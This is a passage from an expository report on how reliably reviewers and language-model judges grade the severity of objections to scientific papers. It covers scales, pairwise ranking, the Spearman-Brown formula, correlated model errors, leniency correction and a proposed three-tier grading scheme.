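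Other studies support parts of this account. Bandalos and Enders also used simulations in *The Effects of Nonnormality and Number of Response Categories on Reliability* and found the largest gains in reliability at five or seven points. Preston and Colman (2000) list several earlier studies that found reliability largely independent of the number of categories. One of these, co-written by Cicchetti and Tyrer, compared scales for rating psychiatric symptoms and found that two categories, three categories and a continuous scale were about equally reliable.

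The best number of tiers depends on how people will use the grades. If someone will average them across graders, five to seven tiers keep useful detail. If each tier triggers an action, such as rejecting a paper, there should be no more tiers than actions. An organization can also do both by collecting scores on a long scale and setting the cut-offs afterwards.

### Ranking objections in pairs

A grader can say which of two objections is worse instead of choosing a tier for each. This avoids differences in leniency and disputes over labels.

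Ranking has two main drawbacks for judging severity. Comparing every pair among ten objections takes 45 judgements, although sorting methods need fewer. A ranking also gives only an order, so it can't show whether the worst objection is serious or trivial. A scheme can solve this second problem by including anchor examples in the comparisons, so that an objection ranked above a known "major" gets at least that grade.

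The third drawback is that people can also disagree about order. Participants in the NeurIPS checklist experiment put pairs of papers in opposite orders almost half the time when they had no checklist.

In Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models chose the better of two answers, and every model favoured whichever came first, despite an instruction not to. Anyone using models to rank objections should therefore run each pair in both orders.

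### Several raters, and why similar models count for less

Averaging reduces random scatter by an amount that a simple formula predicts. Suppose each score for an objection is the sum of its severity, which varies between objections with variance V, and an error with variance E. The reliability of one rater is the share of the variance that comes from severity:

r = V / (V + E)

If *k* raters make independent errors, averaging their scores leaves V unchanged and reduces the error variance to E/k. The reliability of the average is therefore

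R = V / (V + E/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the *Spearman-Brown formula*. Solving it for the number of raters gives

k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

Bornmann and colleagues found a mean ICC of 0.34 for journal reviews. At that level of agreement, a reliability of 0.8 would require eight raters (0.8 × 0.66 / (0.34 × 0.2) = 7.8). The four-funder study used the same formula with a target of 0.75 and found that the Norwegian Cancer Society would need 8 reviewers per application and Foundation Dam would need 14, but each had fewer than five on average.

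These reliabilities describe scores for whole papers and applications, so the number for single objections could be higher or lower. The formula also assumes that raters work separately, but raters who see one another's grades may share errors.

If any two raters' errors correlate at *c*, averaging k raters reduces the error variance only from E to E(1 + (k − 1)c)/k. As k grows, this approaches cE instead of zero, which limits reliability. The table starts from a single-rater reliability of 0.34.

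| Correlation between errors | Raters needed for 0.8 | Limit with any number of raters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 13 | 0.91 |
| 0.10 | 32 | 0.84 |
| 0.39 | Impossible | 0.57 |

The 0.39 comes from Kohli, who had nine models from seven developers label 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair had already been labelled by 100 people. A panel of k raters is equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)c) independent raters. With c at 0.39, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent raters, and even an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to only 2.6. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 on the same kinds of task.

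When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Rewording the prompt barely changed the correlation between their errors, and asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 0.46. Using models from different companies barely helped, since pairs from the same company correlated only slightly more than other pairs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models often share mistakes, and that more accurate models share them more often. Better models may therefore add less to a panel than their individual accuracy suggests.

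The pattern appears in other tasks, though none of these studies concerns severity. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) comes closest to severity grading, because its models graded items on ordered scales. In seven such tests, the median of several judges never clearly beat the most accurate judge. Identifying that judge, though, requires a set of items with trusted grades.

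Shared errors also make a panel look more reliable than it is. If each model has a reliability of 0.34 and their errors correlate at 0.39, their scores will correlate at 0.34 + 0.66 × 0.39, or 0.60. Someone who took 0.60 as the reliability of one model would conclude from the Spearman-Brown formula that three models are enough to reach 0.8, but no number of these models would reach it. The LLM judges in the Nature-family study may also share errors, since they agreed strongly with each other but much less with the scientists.

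### Correcting a known leniency difference

If one grader is consistently harsher than a trusted panel, having the panel regrade a sample can show by how much. Suppose a model rates 400 of 1,000 valid objections as major and the other 600 as minor. Experts on the panel who can't see the model's grades regrade a random 100 from each group. They rate 60 of the model's majors and 5 of its minors as major.

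The experts would then probably have called 400 × 0.60 + 600 × 0.05 = 270 of the 1,000 objections major. With samples of this size, the 95% interval is roughly 224 to 316. The experts have to check both groups, because if they had looked only at the objections the model called major, as reviewers mostly did with Claude's vulnerability reports, they would have missed the 30 upgrades and estimated 240.

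The same sample can correct later batches. The model called 240 of the experts' estimated 270 majors major, a hit rate of 0.89, and 160 of their 730 minors, a false-alarm rate of 0.22. If the model then calls half of a new batch major, the corrected share is

(observed share − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

or (0.50 − 0.22) / (0.89 − 0.22), which is about 42%. This is the *Rogan-Gladen correction*. Kim and colleagues used it to remove false matches from their estimate of how often two reviewers raise the same criticism.

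The correction works only while the two rates stay the same, so a new model, prompt or field needs a new sample. It also corrects the total without showing which "major" ratings are wrong. For a single objection, the sample can provide at most a probability, such as a 60% chance that an expert would confirm this model's "major". If the experts disagree, the correction moves the model towards one panel's standard rather than towards the truth.

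### The strongest objection in a review

Many readers look first at the worst grade in a review, which is also the grade most likely to be too high. Suppose a reviewer raises ten minor objections and each has an independent 10% chance of being graded major. The chance that none is graded major is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so about 65% of such reviews will contain at least one minor objection wrongly graded major.

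| Minor objections | Reviews with a false major, 10% error rate | Reviews with a false major, 1% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% |
| 36 | 98% | 30% |

The last row matches the median number of concerns that one GPT model raised per paper. A long review is therefore likely to contain a serious-looking objection even if the paper has no serious problem. This result depends on the assumption that errors are independent. If one very harsh reviewer in ten produced all the false majors, at the same overall rate of 10%, only 10% of reviews would contain any.

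A review may report no serious objection even when the paper has a serious flaw. Suppose reviewers notice a third of serious flaws, roughly as they did in the *BMJ* experiment, and grade 90% of those they notice as major. A serious flaw would then be graded major in 30% of reviews.

| | 10% error rate | 1% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sound paper gets no major | 35% | 90% |
| Flawed paper gets no major | 24% | 63% |
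| Chance that a paper with no major is sound | 59% | 59% |
| Chance that a paper with a major is flawed | 54% | 79% |

The last two rows assume that half of all papers have a serious flaw. At the 10% error rate, a clean report is rare even for a sound paper, and a major grade barely changes the chance that the paper has a serious flaw. Reducing false majors makes the major grade much more informative, but a clean report raises the chance that the paper is sound only from 50% to 59% in both columns. That figure depends on how many serious flaws reviewers notice and grade correctly.

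A report of "no serious objection" should state how many objections the reviewer graded and how many planted serious flaws the same reviewer catches. A second opinion is worth getting for the major grade. If two graders each wrongly choose "major" 10% of the time and their errors are independent, requiring both to choose it cuts the error rate to 1%, though it will also remove some deserved majors. Asking the same model twice would achieve much less.

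### A three-tier scheme

The following scheme puts these remedies together. Before anyone grades, an editor writes down the paper's main conclusion in one sentence. Authors can rescue almost any paper by claiming less, so narrowing that sentence doesn't count as a repair. Each grader then decides whether the objection is correct. If it is, the grader chooses a tier:

| Tier | Definition |
|---|---|
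| Minor | The paper still supports its main conclusion |
| Major | The paper does not support its conclusion as it stands, but the authors could settle the matter with data they already have |
| Fatal | The paper does not support its conclusion, and only new data could settle the matter |

Suppose the editor writes that the original breathing course lowers anxiety. The paper gives the average improvement of the 60 volunteers who finished.

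| Objection, all correct | Does the paper still support its conclusion? | Would settling it need new data? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| The study has no control group | No | Yes | Fatal |
| The average leaves out 25 people who dropped out but filled in both questionnaires | No | No | Major |
| Nobody checked whether the improvement lasted six months | Yes | Yes | Minor |
| Six of the 60 volunteers started taking medication for anxiety during the course | Unclear | No | Major, borderline |

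Answering the objection about six months would require new data, but the conclusion doesn't mention lasting effects. On a scale that rates every request for an experiment as critical, this objection would rank as high as the missing control group.

The medication objection is borderline because six people may be too few to produce the whole improvement, so one grader could reasonably choose minor and another major. The scheme needs a fixed rule for such cases, and the rule can depend on the consequences of a wrong grade. Here it can favor major, because the authors would only have to repeat the calculation without the six people. A case between major and fatal should stay major until a second grader, who hasn't seen the first grade, also chooses fatal. In both cases the grader marks the objection as borderline, so that readers can tell a small difference in judgment from a real dispute.

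Nobody has tested this scheme, and the results for Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues' tiers suggest that definitions alone won't produce high agreement. A pilot would need two people to grade the same list separately, then regrade some of the objections weeks later.

Higher agreement would not make the grades right. Sattler and colleagues note that if every rater gives a 3 to a proposal that deserves a 5, the raters agree perfectly on a wrong score.

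The three tiers have a blind spot of this kind. An objection that a larger trial answered the same question ten years ago doesn't weaken the breathing study's conclusion, so every careful grader will rate it "minor". The same is true of an objection that the researchers never obtained the volunteers' consent. An editor might reject the paper for either reason, so a form that uses these tiers needs separate questions about originality and ethics.
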